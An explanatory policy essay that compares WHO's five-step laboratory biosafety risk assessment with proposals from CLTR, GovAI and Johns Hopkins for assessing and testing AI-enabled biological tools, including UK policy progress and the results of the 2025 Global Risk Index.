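# Laboratory biosafety risk assessment as a model for governing AI-enabled biological tools

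## How laboratories assess biological risk

AI-enabled biological tools are specialised AI systems trained on biological data to make predictions, designs or simulations. To judge how dangerous such a tool is, governments can test what it can do, or they can assess the risk of its use, as laboratories do with pathogens. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, argued in 2024 that governments should start with risk assessment.

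AlphaFold, a protein structure predictor built by Google DeepMind, is a harmless example of a biological tool. It uses a protein's amino acid sequence to predict its folded shape, which a biologist might otherwise spend months finding by experiment. Some biological tools, called biological design tools, propose new sequences, molecules or organisms. Frontier models are the highly capable general-purpose systems behind leading chatbots and agents. They can discuss a protein, write software and draft a letter, whereas AlphaFold only predicts structures, and its user has to know what to do with them.

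Biosafety means preventing accidental exposure to biological agents or their accidental release. Biosecurity means preventing their theft, misuse or deliberate release, and it also covers related knowledge and equipment. The World Health Organization (WHO) designed the method described below mainly for accidents, and how well it can handle deliberate misuse is a separate question.

### The five steps

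WHO set out its method for assessing laboratory risk in 2020, in the fourth edition of its *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* and a companion volume, *Risk assessment*. The method distinguishes hazard from risk. A hazard is something that could cause harm, here a biological agent such as a virus or bacterium. Risk combines the likelihood of an incident with the severity of the harm it would cause. In WHO's example, a vial of blood containing Ebola virus is a hazard, but it poses no risk to staff until someone comes into contact with the blood. Initial risk is the risk of a piece of work before anyone adds safeguards, and residual risk is what remains afterwards.

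An assessment begins with gathering information. The team asks which agent the laboratory will handle, how it spreads, how small a dose can infect and whether a treatment exists. It also asks what staff will do with the agent, in what volume and with which equipment, and considers the condition of the building and the competence of the staff. WHO tells assessors to interview staff and read the scientific literature. The team takes the infectious dose from published work rather than exposing anyone to the agent to measure it. When the agent is new and data are missing, WHO advises treating every specimen as potentially infectious.

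Next the team evaluates the risk, judging likelihood and consequence separately. According to WHO, a low infectious dose makes an exposure more serious but not more likely. Needles and badly trained staff raise the likelihood, while a high concentration of the agent raises both likelihood and consequence. The team then compares the result with the level of risk the organisation will accept. Each organisation sets this level itself, except where national law prescribes it, but the level cannot be zero unless the organisation decides not to do the work.

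If the initial risk is too high, the third step is to choose a strategy. A laboratory can remove the hazard by using a killed or harmless substitute, reduce it by working with smaller amounts, isolate it inside a cabinet, protect people with equipment and vaccination, or change the procedure. The fourth step turns the strategy into specific controls, with training and written instructions. The team then estimates the residual risk, and someone with the authority to accept that risk approves or refuses the work. Controls can also add risk, as when several layers of protective clothing make people clumsy and more likely to have accidents.

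The fifth step is review, typically once a year, and sooner after an accident or a change in the agent, staff, equipment or procedure. If the team finds something new, it returns to the first step. In practice, experienced assessors do not follow the steps in order, which WHO accepts as long as they consider everything relevant before choosing controls.

### One pathogen, several procedures

Laboratories usually combine likelihood and consequence in a grid. WHO's simplified version has three columns for likelihood (unlikely, possible, likely) and three rows for consequence (negligible, moderate, severe), and each cell gives a risk rating from very low to very high.

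The risk of working with a pathogen depends on the procedure as well as the pathogen itself. For example, a hospital laboratory might test sputum (coughed-up mucus) for a pathogen that spreads through the air, infects at a low dose and responds to available treatment. The laboratory first inactivates the sample so that the pathogen can no longer infect, then runs a polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which detects the pathogen by copying its genetic material. Exposure is unlikely and its consequences are negligible, so the initial risk is very low. Growing the same pathogen in flasks of under 50 millilitres to study its resistance to antibiotics carries a high initial risk, because exposure is likely and its consequences are moderate. The pathogen is alive and present in much larger amounts, and handling it can release droplets into the air.

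WHO's own ratings for these two procedures, and for two that fall between them, run as follows.

| Procedure | Likelihood / consequence | Initial risk | Controls | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCR on inactivated sputum | Unlikely / negligible | Very low | Core requirements | Very low |
| Preparing sputum for the microscope | Unlikely / moderate | Low | Core requirements | Very low |
| Culture on solid medium to test antibiotics | Possible / moderate | Medium | Core requirements plus, for example, respiratory protection | Low |
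| Culture in small quantities to characterise strains | Likely / moderate | High | Core requirements plus, for example, a biological safety cabinet | Low to medium |

Core requirements are the basic good practices WHO expects of every laboratory. A biological safety cabinet is an enclosed, ventilated workspace that keeps airborne droplets away from the user.

The first row is a weaker comparison because a dead pathogen is hardly the same hazard as a live one, and WHO itself counts inactivation as a way of eliminating the hazard. But the other three rows all involve the same species, and the rating still rises from low to high because of what people do with it. A list of dangerous pathogens would give all of these procedures a single entry. Depending on where the list-maker drew the line, this would mean needless expense for the PCR bench or too little protection for the culture work.

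The grid is much less exact than it looks, because the team chooses ratings such as "likely" and "moderate" by judgement. The longer template in WHO's companion volume has five grades on each scale, with short definitions (a "major" consequence is an infection that causes lost working time but no permanent harm), and WHO also allows numerical scoring. WHO wants assessments to be repeatable and comparable, but accepts that results will vary considerably between laboratories because their staff, buildings and funding differ.

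### Risk groups and biosafety levels

For decades laboratories relied on a simpler scheme, and many still use its terms. It ranks agents by risk group and laboratories by biosafety level. CDC's *Biological Risk Assessment*, a chapter from an earlier edition of the American biosafety manual, describes four risk groups, from agents that do not make healthy adults ill (group 1) to agents likely to cause serious or lethal disease for which there is usually no treatment (group 4). The four biosafety levels are based on a laboratory's working practices, safety equipment and building. At the upper levels the building itself helps contain the agent, for instance by drawing air inwards so that nothing drifts out.

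Earlier editions of WHO's laboratory biosafety manual used both four risk groups for agents and four biosafety levels for laboratories. WHO concluded that this had encouraged people to match group to level, for example by assuming that a group 3 agent needs a level 3 laboratory whatever the work. In 2020 it stopped using the levels to organise controls and sorted them by assessed risk instead. Core requirements cover most diagnostic and clinical work. Heightened control measures are added where the assessment shows they are needed, and a very small amount of work, such as research on eradicated pathogens, needs maximum containment.

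WHO had two reasons for this approach. High-containment buildings are expensive to run, and it wanted rules that poorly funded laboratories could follow. It also held that a laboratory is "only as good as its least competent worker", and a review of recent laboratory infections had traced most of them to human factors rather than engineering failures.

American guidance has changed less. *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, published by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health, takes "protocol-driven risk assessment" as its core principle, on the grounds that no single document could foresee every combination of risk and safeguard. But it keeps the four biosafety levels. *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021), from ABSA International, an association of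 biosafety professionals, lists criteria for each level and a parallel set for work with animals. The earlier edition of BMBL already included a warning that risk groups "correlate with but do not equate to" biosafety levels. The two manuals share this reasoning but differ on whether a fixed scale helps people apply it or leads them to skip it.

### Who assesses, who checks and what British law requires

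The people who do laboratory work also assess its risks. WHO recommends a team that knows the agent, the procedure, the rooms and the staff, which in practice means lead scientists, laboratory managers, technicians and a biosafety officer. The weakness of this approach is that the assessors also want the work to go ahead. Outside review addresses this, and countries differ in how much of it they require. The American biosafety manual is advisory, but CDC notes that institutions funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) must follow NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA, which require a local biosafety committee to review all experiments that are not exempt.

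In England, Wales and Scotland, *The Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014* require a responsible person to have the risks to health and the environment assessed before contained work with genetically modified micro-organisms begins. The assessor identifies the harmful properties of the organisms and the inserted genetic material, sets a provisional level of risk, and adjusts it for the nature of the work and the surroundings that an escape would reach. The assessor then chooses containment measures from a statutory table. The most demanding measure chosen sets the containment level for the whole activity, and the activity's class, from 1 (no or negligible risk) to 4 (high risk), takes the same number. The class is therefore assigned at the end of the assessment, and it applies to an activity, whereas a risk group applies to an organism.

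For work in class 2 and above, the laboratory must take advice on the assessment from a genetic modification safety committee and send the assessment to the authorities. Class 2 work at a new site can start after 45 days if the authorities raise no objection. Work in classes 3 and 4 needs their written consent, and they have up to 90 days to decide on a new site. The authorities check whether the assessment is adequate and the class is correct, and they can suspend or end the work at any time. The laboratory must revisit the assessment as soon as there is reason to doubt it, keep the record for at least ten years after the work stops, and report accidents immediately.

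The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, administers the system, and its specialist inspectors can also inspect class 1 work, which needs no individual notification. HSE lists other laws that can apply, including the Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations 2002, parts of which cover biological agents generally. British law handles malice separately from accidents, through the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, which covers the security of listed pathogens and toxins.

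### How well the method works

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often people catch infections in laboratories. For *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) searched journals, databases and online reports and found 309 infections, eight of them fatal, and 16 escapes of a pathogen from containment. They attributed 69% of the infections to procedural errors, such as poor technique or the wrong protective equipment. Agents in risk group 2, the second-lowest, caused 81% of the infections.

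Those percentages depend heavily on one bacterium. *Salmonella* Typhimurium accounts for 154 of the 309 cases, 109 of them from a single outbreak in American teaching and clinical laboratories. Without it, the share due to procedural error drops to about 41% and the share from group 2 agents to about 63%. Still, many infections come from agents that people regard as fairly low-risk. Blacksell and colleagues suggest that more people handle these agents, and perhaps with less care. By contrast, 12 of the 16 escapes involved group 3 agents.

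Incident counts also don't show how many people each incident infected. In 2019, a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant, and the resulting escape, one of the 16, led to 10,528 cases of brucellosis, a bacterial disease. That is more than thirty times the total number of laboratory infections in the review. An assessor whose records held only routine needle pricks and spills would have had little warning of an outbreak that large.

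Few countries require laboratories to report accidents, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*, and Blacksell and colleagues think their own total may be only a small part of the true number. A newer review by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues (2025), *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, found 712 infections between 2000 and 2024. This higher number does not show that laboratories have become more dangerous, because the two reviews cover different periods and are of different kinds. Dhawan and colleagues also describe most causes as unknown or under-reported, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier review's finding that only 9% were unknown. Part of the explanation may be that Blacksell and colleagues counted suspected breaches of procedure as procedural errors.

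Even a complete count of infections would not show how risky the work is without the number of people exposed. CDC warns that reports seldom provide enough information to calculate a rate, and that many infections from one agent may only mean that many people work with it. Laboratories have probably become safer since a 1951 survey of about 5,000 American laboratories found 1,342 infections and 39 deaths. No one knows how much of that improvement is due to risk assessment rather than better equipment and diagnostic methods that no longer require growing the pathogen. In their review, Blacksell and colleagues recommend the risk-based approach, but they did not compare laboratories that use it with those that follow fixed biosafety levels. Three people who worked on WHO's risk assessment volume also co-wrote the review.

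The evidence for individual controls also has gaps. WHO asks laboratories to base their choice of heightened controls on peer-reviewed studies or other reliable sources. Where there are none, it asks laboratories to test the control themselves and consider publishing the result. WHO does not accept that engineering controls are always more effective than protective equipment, though many countries rank them that way. Simply adding more safeguards is not a solution, because staff find ways around burdens that seem pointless, as CDC cautions.

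The PCR test on sputum is very low risk only if the inactivation treatment has killed the pathogen, and such treatments can fail. Blacksell and colleagues record that American military laboratories shipped live anthrax in 2015 after incomplete inactivation. WHO prescribes validation of these treatments, which means measuring what survives them. An assessment may draw mostly on published work and expert judgement, but it still depends on a direct test to show that inactivation works.

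## CLTR's case for assessing biological tools before testing them

Governments worried about dangerous AI models have mostly set out to test them. Britain founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI), since renamed the AI Security Institute, in 2023, and leading AI companies agreed to let it test their frontier models before release and to deal with any problems it found. A direct test of what a model can do is usually called a capability evaluation. Some evaluations are automated, with a program giving the model set tasks and scoring its answers. In red-teaming, people try to get harmful output from the model.

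In 2024 Smith, Rose and two other CLTR researchers argued in *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)* that this approach would not carry over to biological tools, at least in the near term. They proposed starting with a literature-based risk assessment, in which assessors judge a tool's risk from published work and expert advice without running it.

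In *Report launch*, Nelson and Rose presented a 2023 CLTR study that traced the development of a biological weapon from first intention to release and asked where AI might help. They also divided biological tools into sub-categories according to what the tools can do, how mature those abilities are and which uses carry a high risk of misuse. They worried that people would overstate the threat or miss it, and hoped that the sub-categories would allow more precise risk assessments. The 2024 proposal relies on these sub-categories, because assessors would look across many of them to find the few that need closer attention.

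### Why testing is hard to start with

Most chatbots take in and produce text, so a tester can ask them much the same questions. Biological tools differ in their inputs, internal design and outputs. For example, a test for a protein design tool would not work on a genome assembly tool, which pieces together fragments of DNA sequence. Each kind of tool may therefore need its own test. It may also need its own testers, because expertise in using one tool may be of little help with another, and a tester who uses a tool badly will probably underestimate its capabilities.

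Smith and colleagues argued that testing could not yet be limited to the riskiest tools because nobody knew how to identify them. A government can choose which frontier models to test by looking at who developed them, because a few companies build nearly all the leading ones. But the best biological tools come from many university groups and firms, and it is hard to predict which of them will produce the next one that needs testing.

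Picking tools by the danger they pose is no easier. Different tools could help with different steps towards a weapon, and it is unclear which steps hold people back the most. A tool that speeds up an easy step adds little risk. The bottleneck also depends on who is trying, since a group with little money would probably get stuck at a different step from a well-funded one.

Testing can also create dangerous information. To find out whether a tool can do a task that a weapon-maker would need, testers may have to use it for that task, which leaves them with a record of how to do it. Smith and colleagues thought this risk and the expense were unlikely to be justified where a government could already learn enough from published work and experts to make a decision.

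Uncertainty about bottlenecks also complicates CLTR's own method, because anyone assessing a tool from papers still has to decide which capabilities matter, and that requires some view of where the hard steps are. Smith and colleagues replied that a literature review takes fewer resources than a test, so assessors can cover many tools without first guessing which are dangerous, and will learn more about the risks as they go. That seems reasonable, but the first round of ratings would still rest on the same poor understanding that made it hard to choose tools for testing.

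One of the premises is also less true now. Smith and colleagues wrote that biological tools "require significant technical skill to use", but AI agents, which plan a task and operate other software to carry it out, can now supply some of that skill. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading AI companies, focuses on tools for biological design and engineering, especially when agents use them. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), a set of slides from the research institute RAND Europe, warns that connecting biological tools to general-purpose AI could lower the barriers to misuse. Agents make it more urgent to know what the tools can do. They also weaken one objection to testing, because an agent that can operate an unfamiliar tool for a novice could do the same for a tester. But a government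 would still need different tests for different tools, and the results could still be dangerous.

### Why training compute is a poor guide

Governments have often used training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, to decide which models deserve attention. Smith and colleagues gave AlphaFold 2 as an example of why this works less well for biological tools. Its training took about 3 × 10²¹ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. As a share of that threshold, AlphaFold 2 used

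3 × 10²¹ ÷ 10²³ = 0.03,

or 3%. Google DeepMind could have trained it 33 times over and still stayed below the line.

Developers above the threshold had to report their plans and how they managed risk, including any efforts to identify dangerous capabilities and prevent theft, but very few were above it. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a 2024 article for the research organisation GovAI, Halstead named three publicly known models that appeared to exceed 10²³ operations (xTrimoPGLM-100B, ESM3 and Galactica), but wrote elsewhere that the rule might apply to only one. President Trump revoked the order in 2025, according to *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*, a 2026 Bloomberg report in The Star. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, more than 3,000 times the figure for AlphaFold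 2. No biological tool had reached that level when Halstead wrote.

A lower threshold would cover more tools without identifying the dangerous ones. At 10²¹ operations, it would include the harmless AlphaFold 2 and every other sequence model trained with that much compute. Compute is a better guide to the risk from chatbots because chatbots trained with more compute tend to be better at most tasks, including dangerous ones. A specialised biological tool may do only one job, and its risk depends largely on what that job is.

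Still, AlphaFold 2 is a single example. It shows that a leading tool can fall far below a compute threshold, but not that dangerous tools do. Smith and colleagues claimed only that compute is less helpful for biological tools than for frontier models, and Halstead called it an open question how well compute predicts the risk of these tools.

### Reading first, then red-teaming, then automated tests

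CLTR's post mainly proposes an order for using assessments and evaluations, although its title suggests a choice between them. Assessors would first review published work and consult experts across many sub-categories of tools. Most sub-categories might need nothing more. If a sub-category looked high-risk and the literature and experts could not supply enough information for a decision, red-teamers might then try the tools directly.

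If the red-teamers got harmful output from a tool, engineers could turn what they learned into an automated test and run it on later tools. Automated test results could also prompt more red-teaming. For example, if a tool gave harmful information in one domain, red-teamers might check whether it did so in another.

Smith and colleagues wrote that the first assessment could help decide "which, if any," future models to evaluate in the later stages, and that it was unclear whether evaluations would be valuable or advisable at all. They recommended settling that question while the assessments were under way. They gave no rule for when the published evidence is sufficient, though a great deal depends on it. Someone who expects papers to leave out a tool's dangerous abilities will want to test much sooner and more often than someone who expects them to reveal most of what matters.

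### Halstead's version

Halstead cited CLTR and also wanted governments to begin with recurring literature-based assessments. Under Halstead's proposal, a government would list potentially dangerous capabilities and judge how much risk a tool with each of them would create. It would then search academic and industry publications for signs that released tools had those capabilities. Depending on what it found, it could order more thorough assessments, fund research on safeguards, issue voluntary guidance or regulate the tools. Halstead thought governments might eventually need to approve especially high-risk tools before their developers could publish them.

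The article also has a stronger argument against early red-teaming than CLTR's. When red-teamers probe a chatbot, they mostly want to know whether it can give non-experts knowledge that experts already have. With a biological tool, they may need to know whether it can produce dangerous knowledge that nobody has yet. Checking whether the output was correct could then require a difficult and very risky laboratory experiment. A review of published papers avoids this problem because it is not meant to discover anything new.

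Even so, Halstead held that governments should not share the results publicly, a condition that does not appear in CLTR's posts. Even a review that contains only published facts could draw attention to the worrying ones by gathering them from a large literature. But if the results are secret, outside scientists cannot correct them, and developers may not find out that a government considers their tool risky unless officials tell them privately.

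Halstead's support is not fully independent, since Smith, Moulange and Nelson, three of the four CLTR authors, commented on earlier drafts, according to the acknowledgements. The method covers only tools already released. Most leading biological tools are open-weight, so anyone can download, run and change their trained parameters. If assessors find one of these tools dangerous, it may be too late to restrict it, but the assessment can still help a government decide what to require of the next tool.

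### What CLTR says about laboratories

CLTR's proposed method and WHO's five-step method both use published evidence and expert judgement, and both involve repeating the assessment regularly. However, CLTR's two posts on the proposal do not mention laboratory biosafety or cite WHO's method.

Rose discussed laboratories when giving evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into engineering biology on 30 April 2024. According to the Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024), Lord Rees asked about two kinds of risk, leaks from laboratories and deliberate misuse of biology, and Rose addressed them separately. On leaks, Rose pointed to HSE's existing responsibilities and called for more open reporting of accidents and near misses, with an annual audit of the findings, because people do not fully understand what causes such accidents.

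For deliberate misuse, Rose started with the people involved and their intentions. Companies that sell synthetic DNA, for instance, should check what a customer has ordered and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Rose mentioned laboratory safety here only as one of the checks on a buyer, who should work somewhere with precautions suited to the order. Later in the session, Rose said accidents and deliberate attacks call for quite different prevention, but that the response to an outbreak is much the same whatever caused it.

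On AI, Rose told the committee that the government should build the expertise to assess what models can do and how dangerous that would be in the hands of different people. It should repeat the assessment periodically, as a "temperature check", and compare what a model offers with what people can already get from the internet. Rose thought the risks were too poorly understood for regulation at that point, but might eventually justify regulation.

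### What became of the three recommendations

Smith, Rose and colleagues, in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, made three recommendations:

1. The government should assess the risks of biological tools through a regular, structured review of literature and expert opinion. AISI would carry out the reviews, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) would lead the work.
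2. AISI and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, should fund and carry out research on technical safeguards. A tool might, for example, refuse certain inputs or reserve some functions for approved users.
3. DSIT should write guidelines for responsible development and ask developers to commit to them voluntarily, while looking into other ways to encourage compliance.

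They thought it was too early to design well-targeted regulation and did not want to hold back useful research. Britain's public health agency has itself used biological tools to study drug resistance in tuberculosis.

By September 2026 the government had made some progress on each recommendation but had not clearly completed any. The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report from July, lists no guidelines for developers of biological tools among its achievements in responsible innovation. The closest item is UKRI's updated *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk*, which covers the use of AI in research on pathogens and toxins and counts unrestricted access to some computational tools as a possible misuse risk. Researchers must assess the risks of each project from the start and look first for safer ways to answer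 the same question. UKRI also expects them to review the assessment regularly. UKRI's *How BBSRC and MRC manage risks of research misuse* announced a new question on the subject for grant applicants from early 2026.

The policy is stronger than a voluntary promise because UKRI can attach conditions to its funding or require a formal risk assessment before the work begins. But it applies only to research that UKRI funds, so it does not cover a company or foreign university that builds a biological tool with other money. The wide spread of developers was one of CLTR's main reasons for treating these tools differently.

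In the July report, ministers also promised to look at options for legislation, including laws to "proportionately mitigate dual-use risks from AI-enabled biological capabilities". This went beyond what CLTR asked for in 2024, although the government had not yet committed to a bill. A week later the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT, the department that CLTR had wanted to lead two of its three recommendations (Civil Service World, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS*, 2026). Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, described responsibility for technology policy as scattered across government.

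In August, ministers were still considering new biological weapons legislation, according to The Star. One option was to require screening of synthetic DNA orders, which Halstead had recommended alongside literature-based assessment. Screening applies at the point where a digital design becomes physical material, so it could reduce the risk whether or not a biological tool produced the design.

It is clearer who would do research on safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, a job notice with a September 2026 deadline, advertises a post leading research on whether access controls, monitoring and changes to the models themselves can limit dangerous capabilities. The notice shows only that the institute plans this research. Halstead had also warned that users can easily and cheaply remove safeguards from tools they can download, which limits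 what even successful research could achieve.

Periodic assessment, CLTR's first recommendation, has moved ahead mainly outside government. CLTR and RAND Europe produced the Global Risk Index in 2025, and Zakaria described plans for a Risk Index Observatory that would repeat such assessments and partly automate the search for new tools. The government has not published such an assessment. DSIT's *A survey into the use of AI in Engineering Biology* asked researchers in June 2025 how they used AI and what risks they saw, but did not rate individual tools. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report covers biology, but it deals with the most advanced AI systems and draws on two years of testing, according to the UK Government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Officials may have assessed biological tools privately, as Halstead advised.

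The AI Security Institute (AISI) is now preparing to test biological tools directly. The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025) had already described a standing capability to evaluate how advanced AI could assist chemical and biological misuse. AISI's new researcher will evaluate specialised biological models, using published experiments and expert review to judge whether good results on a computer would hold up in a laboratory. The researcher will also help decide which models AISI should investigate, a problem CLTR had hoped a broad literature review would solve first.

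## The case for direct tests, and what a literature-based index found

The most developed argument for testing biological tools before release also starts from experience with dangerous biology. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) drew on decades of debate about dual-use research, which is useful but could cause serious harm through accident or misuse. Most of the team work at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, an American research group that studies pandemics and biological weapons. They wanted the models themselves evaluated early enough for developers to act on the results, whereas CLTR wanted governments to begin by reading about the tools.

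### A short list of capabilities

Nobody can test a model for every way it might contribute to harm, so Pannu and colleagues put pandemics first. They would look for capabilities that make it much easier to create something that spreads through people, animals or plants. A toxin, or a pathogen that does not spread, can still hurt many people, but the harm is self-limiting. The later journal version, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues), acknowledges that traditional biosafety pays more attention to common, less serious accidents.

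They also advised against building tests around lists of known pathogens, because a tool might help with a pathogen that nobody has listed, and a list can make officials feel safer than they should. Lists are easy to apply and still help governments control who can obtain or export an organism, but a test should measure a general ability, such as the ability to help make pathogens more transmissible. In the preprint, they wanted evaluations to cover high-consequence risks whatever the user intends, since accidents can start outbreaks too. Rose, by contrast, had approached misuse by asking who might want to do harm.

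Before testing begins, developers and governments would set a threshold for unacceptable risk and decide what to do if a model crosses it. For example, the developer might remove dangerous information from the model or restrict access to approved users. Settling this in advance matters because academic researchers usually expect to release their code and trained parameters. A group with a finished model and a paper ready to submit has little reason to call a borderline result dangerous.

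At the time, researchers had fully achieved and validated only one of the worrying AI capabilities that Pannu and colleagues gave as examples. The group thought tests would be very informative even if most models turned out to have none of these capabilities. But their plan has the problem Halstead raised, that somebody may have to make a new design to find out whether it works. The US government had asked for "peaceful proxy" evaluations, which would measure a dangerous ability with little risk of an accident, but Pannu and colleagues still described laboratory validation as an ongoing challenge.

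### Tests that developers already run

CLTR had objected that different tools need different tests. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security offered a partial answer in December 2024, when it responded to the US AI Safety Institute's request for information on chemical and biological models. Its *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) proposed a standard suite of safety tests, which the government or another outside body could supply so that developers would not each have to invent their own. Some of the tests could come from benchmarks that developers already use to measure performance.

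The developers of ESM3, a large protein model, had tried this. They used data from ProteinGym, which includes 217 sets of laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins. Testers compare a model's predictions of these effects with the measurements. The developers compared two versions of ESM3, one trained without sequences resembling potentially concerning viral proteins. That version was worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but kept most of its ability with other proteins.

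Such a test uses existing measurements, so nobody has to make anything dangerous to run it. But it shows only how well a model predicts effects already measured, not whether its new designs would work. The center accepted that the method would not suit every biological tool, but it would suit the largest ones, which all design proteins or genomes.

CLTR had also argued that governments could not yet tell which tools to test. The center suggested three grounds for scrutiny: the developer's own claims about what a model can do, training on highly sensitive biological data, and training compute above 10²³ operations. Checking developers' claims is itself a small literature review. The center also endorsed CLTR's kind of assessment, partly to find models to test next. The two sides are therefore closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Smith and colleagues left open whether tests would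 ever be worthwhile, while the center thought an accurate assessment would ultimately require them.

### What papers leave out

The main objection to a literature review is that it can use only what developers have made public, and by then it is usually too late to restrict an open-weight tool. Authors also report only the abilities they set out to measure, so a dangerous ability that nobody looked for will not appear in their papers. Some companies have looked for dangerous abilities, but according to Pannu and colleagues, they kept the content of their biosecurity evaluations private because publishing it might help someone do harm. Assessors would miss these findings unless the companies shared them in confidence.

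On the other hand, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pointed out that the abilities that make a biological tool useful are often the ones that could make it dangerous. A careful reader can therefore learn something about the risk from the benchmark scores developers publish to show that their tools work. The center used this overlap to argue for turning performance benchmarks into safety tests, but the overlap supports CLTR's case just as well. The exception is an ability that only an attacker would want. Developers have no reason to measure it, so it would probably not appear in a paper or a reused benchmark, and someone would have to design a test for it.

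Direct tests can mislead too. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, warn that a model may score well because the test resembles its training data, or because the model relies on simple features of a sequence, such as its length, rather than on the biology.

Good results on a computer may not carry over to a laboratory either. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study of 153 people, in which chatbot access did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. In another study, of computer-based biology tasks only, novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone. Both studies concerned chatbots, and their tasks differed too much for a direct comparison. Still, the difference in results is a reason for caution about any test of a biological tool done only on a computer.

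### From 1,131 tools to 57

The Global Risk Index, which CLTR and RAND Europe produced in 2025, was the first large trial of the literature-based approach. It had eight categories of tool:

- viral vector design (viral vectors are viruses that carry genes into cells, for instance in gene therapy)
- protein engineering
- small biomolecule design
- genetic modification and genome design
- pathogen property prediction
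- immune system modelling and vaccine design
- host–pathogen interaction prediction
- experimental design, simulation and automation

Zakaria reports that a literature search found 890 tools, experts suggested 196 and a targeted search added 45, for a total of 1,131. The literature search alone would have missed more than a fifth of them, so CLTR had good reason to want experts involved. Chan and colleagues, citing CLTR's web page on the index, give a total of 1,107. Both reports list 76 countries, and the small difference in the totals does not affect the ratings.

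The assessors then narrowed the list to 367 tools that might be among the most capable of their kind. From these they picked 57 for detailed assessment, aiming to cover different tasks, technical designs and capabilities relevant to misuse. This was a sensible way to survey a varied field, but the 57 are about 5% of the tools found and are not a random sample, so their ratings cannot be generalized to the rest. The assessors may also have left out a risky tool because a similar one was already in the set.

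The index combines three measures into one score for each of the 57 tools: capabilities relevant to misuse, maturity (how far developed the tool is) and availability (how easily people can get it). A powerful tool that outsiders cannot obtain should therefore score lower than an equally powerful one that anyone can download. The scores fell into three bands.

| Rating | Meaning | Tools | Share of the 57 |
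|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber | Consider action | 15 | 26% |
| Green | No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

Chan and colleagues report that eight of the 13 red tools (61.5%) were fully open source and that 47 of all 57 tools (82.5%) had at least one open-source component.

Some of the openness among red tools is a product of the method, because availability counts towards the score. Chan and colleagues also report a more telling result, that the index showed no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility. If developers had been holding back their more worrying tools, those tools should have been harder to obtain. Few developers seem to add other protections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a separate survey in which only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards.

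### What a red rating means

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, a project page, describes red tools as "high concern" and amber ones as needing case-by-case follow-up. A red rating means that assessors, working mainly from published evidence and expert advice, judged a leading tool to have worrying capabilities and to be mature and available enough to justify action. It does not mean that anyone has misused the tool, or that a particular person could turn its output into a working pathogen, which would also depend on their skills, materials and laboratory.

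The rating also does not show how much the tool adds to what people could already do with published data and older software. Chan and colleagues call this one of the central unanswered questions about openly released models. A red rating does not show that the tool does more harm than good, either. Zakaria recommends that future assessments include cost–benefit analysis and threat modelling (working out who might cause harm and how). Without these analyses, a government can use the rating to decide which tools to examine next, but it would need more evidence before restricting one.

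The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports the result as 23% of the highest-performing tools having "high misuse potential". This is a fair summary if readers understand that the assessors inferred the potential and did not measure it. The figure does not mean that nearly a quarter of all biological tools are dangerous.

A green rating also needs careful interpretation, because "no immediate action required" is a weaker claim than "safe". A tool may be rated green only because nobody has reported its most dangerous ability.

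### Can published evidence identify risky tools?

The index supports CLTR's claim that assessors can survey the field without first knowing which tools are dangerous. It narrowed over a thousand tools of very different kinds to 13 for governments to look at first. Testing every tool would probably have cost far more.

Zakaria recommends urgent, deeper assessment of the priority tools through evaluations and red-teaming, which means that published evidence was not enough for the tools of greatest concern. The recommendation matches the order that Smith and colleagues proposed, and the center's idea of using reviews to choose models for testing.

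The eight red tools that are fully open source are the best argument for the Johns Hopkins position. Testing them now cannot take back the copies people already have, but an evaluation before release could have come in time to limit access, if the developers had agreed to it. Getting all developers to agree would be hard, because the 57 tools came from 24 countries. More than 100 people, many of them academic developers, have signed a voluntary commitment to evaluate their systems before release, but Pannu and colleagues knew of no published third-party biosecurity assessment of any model trained on biological sequences or structures.

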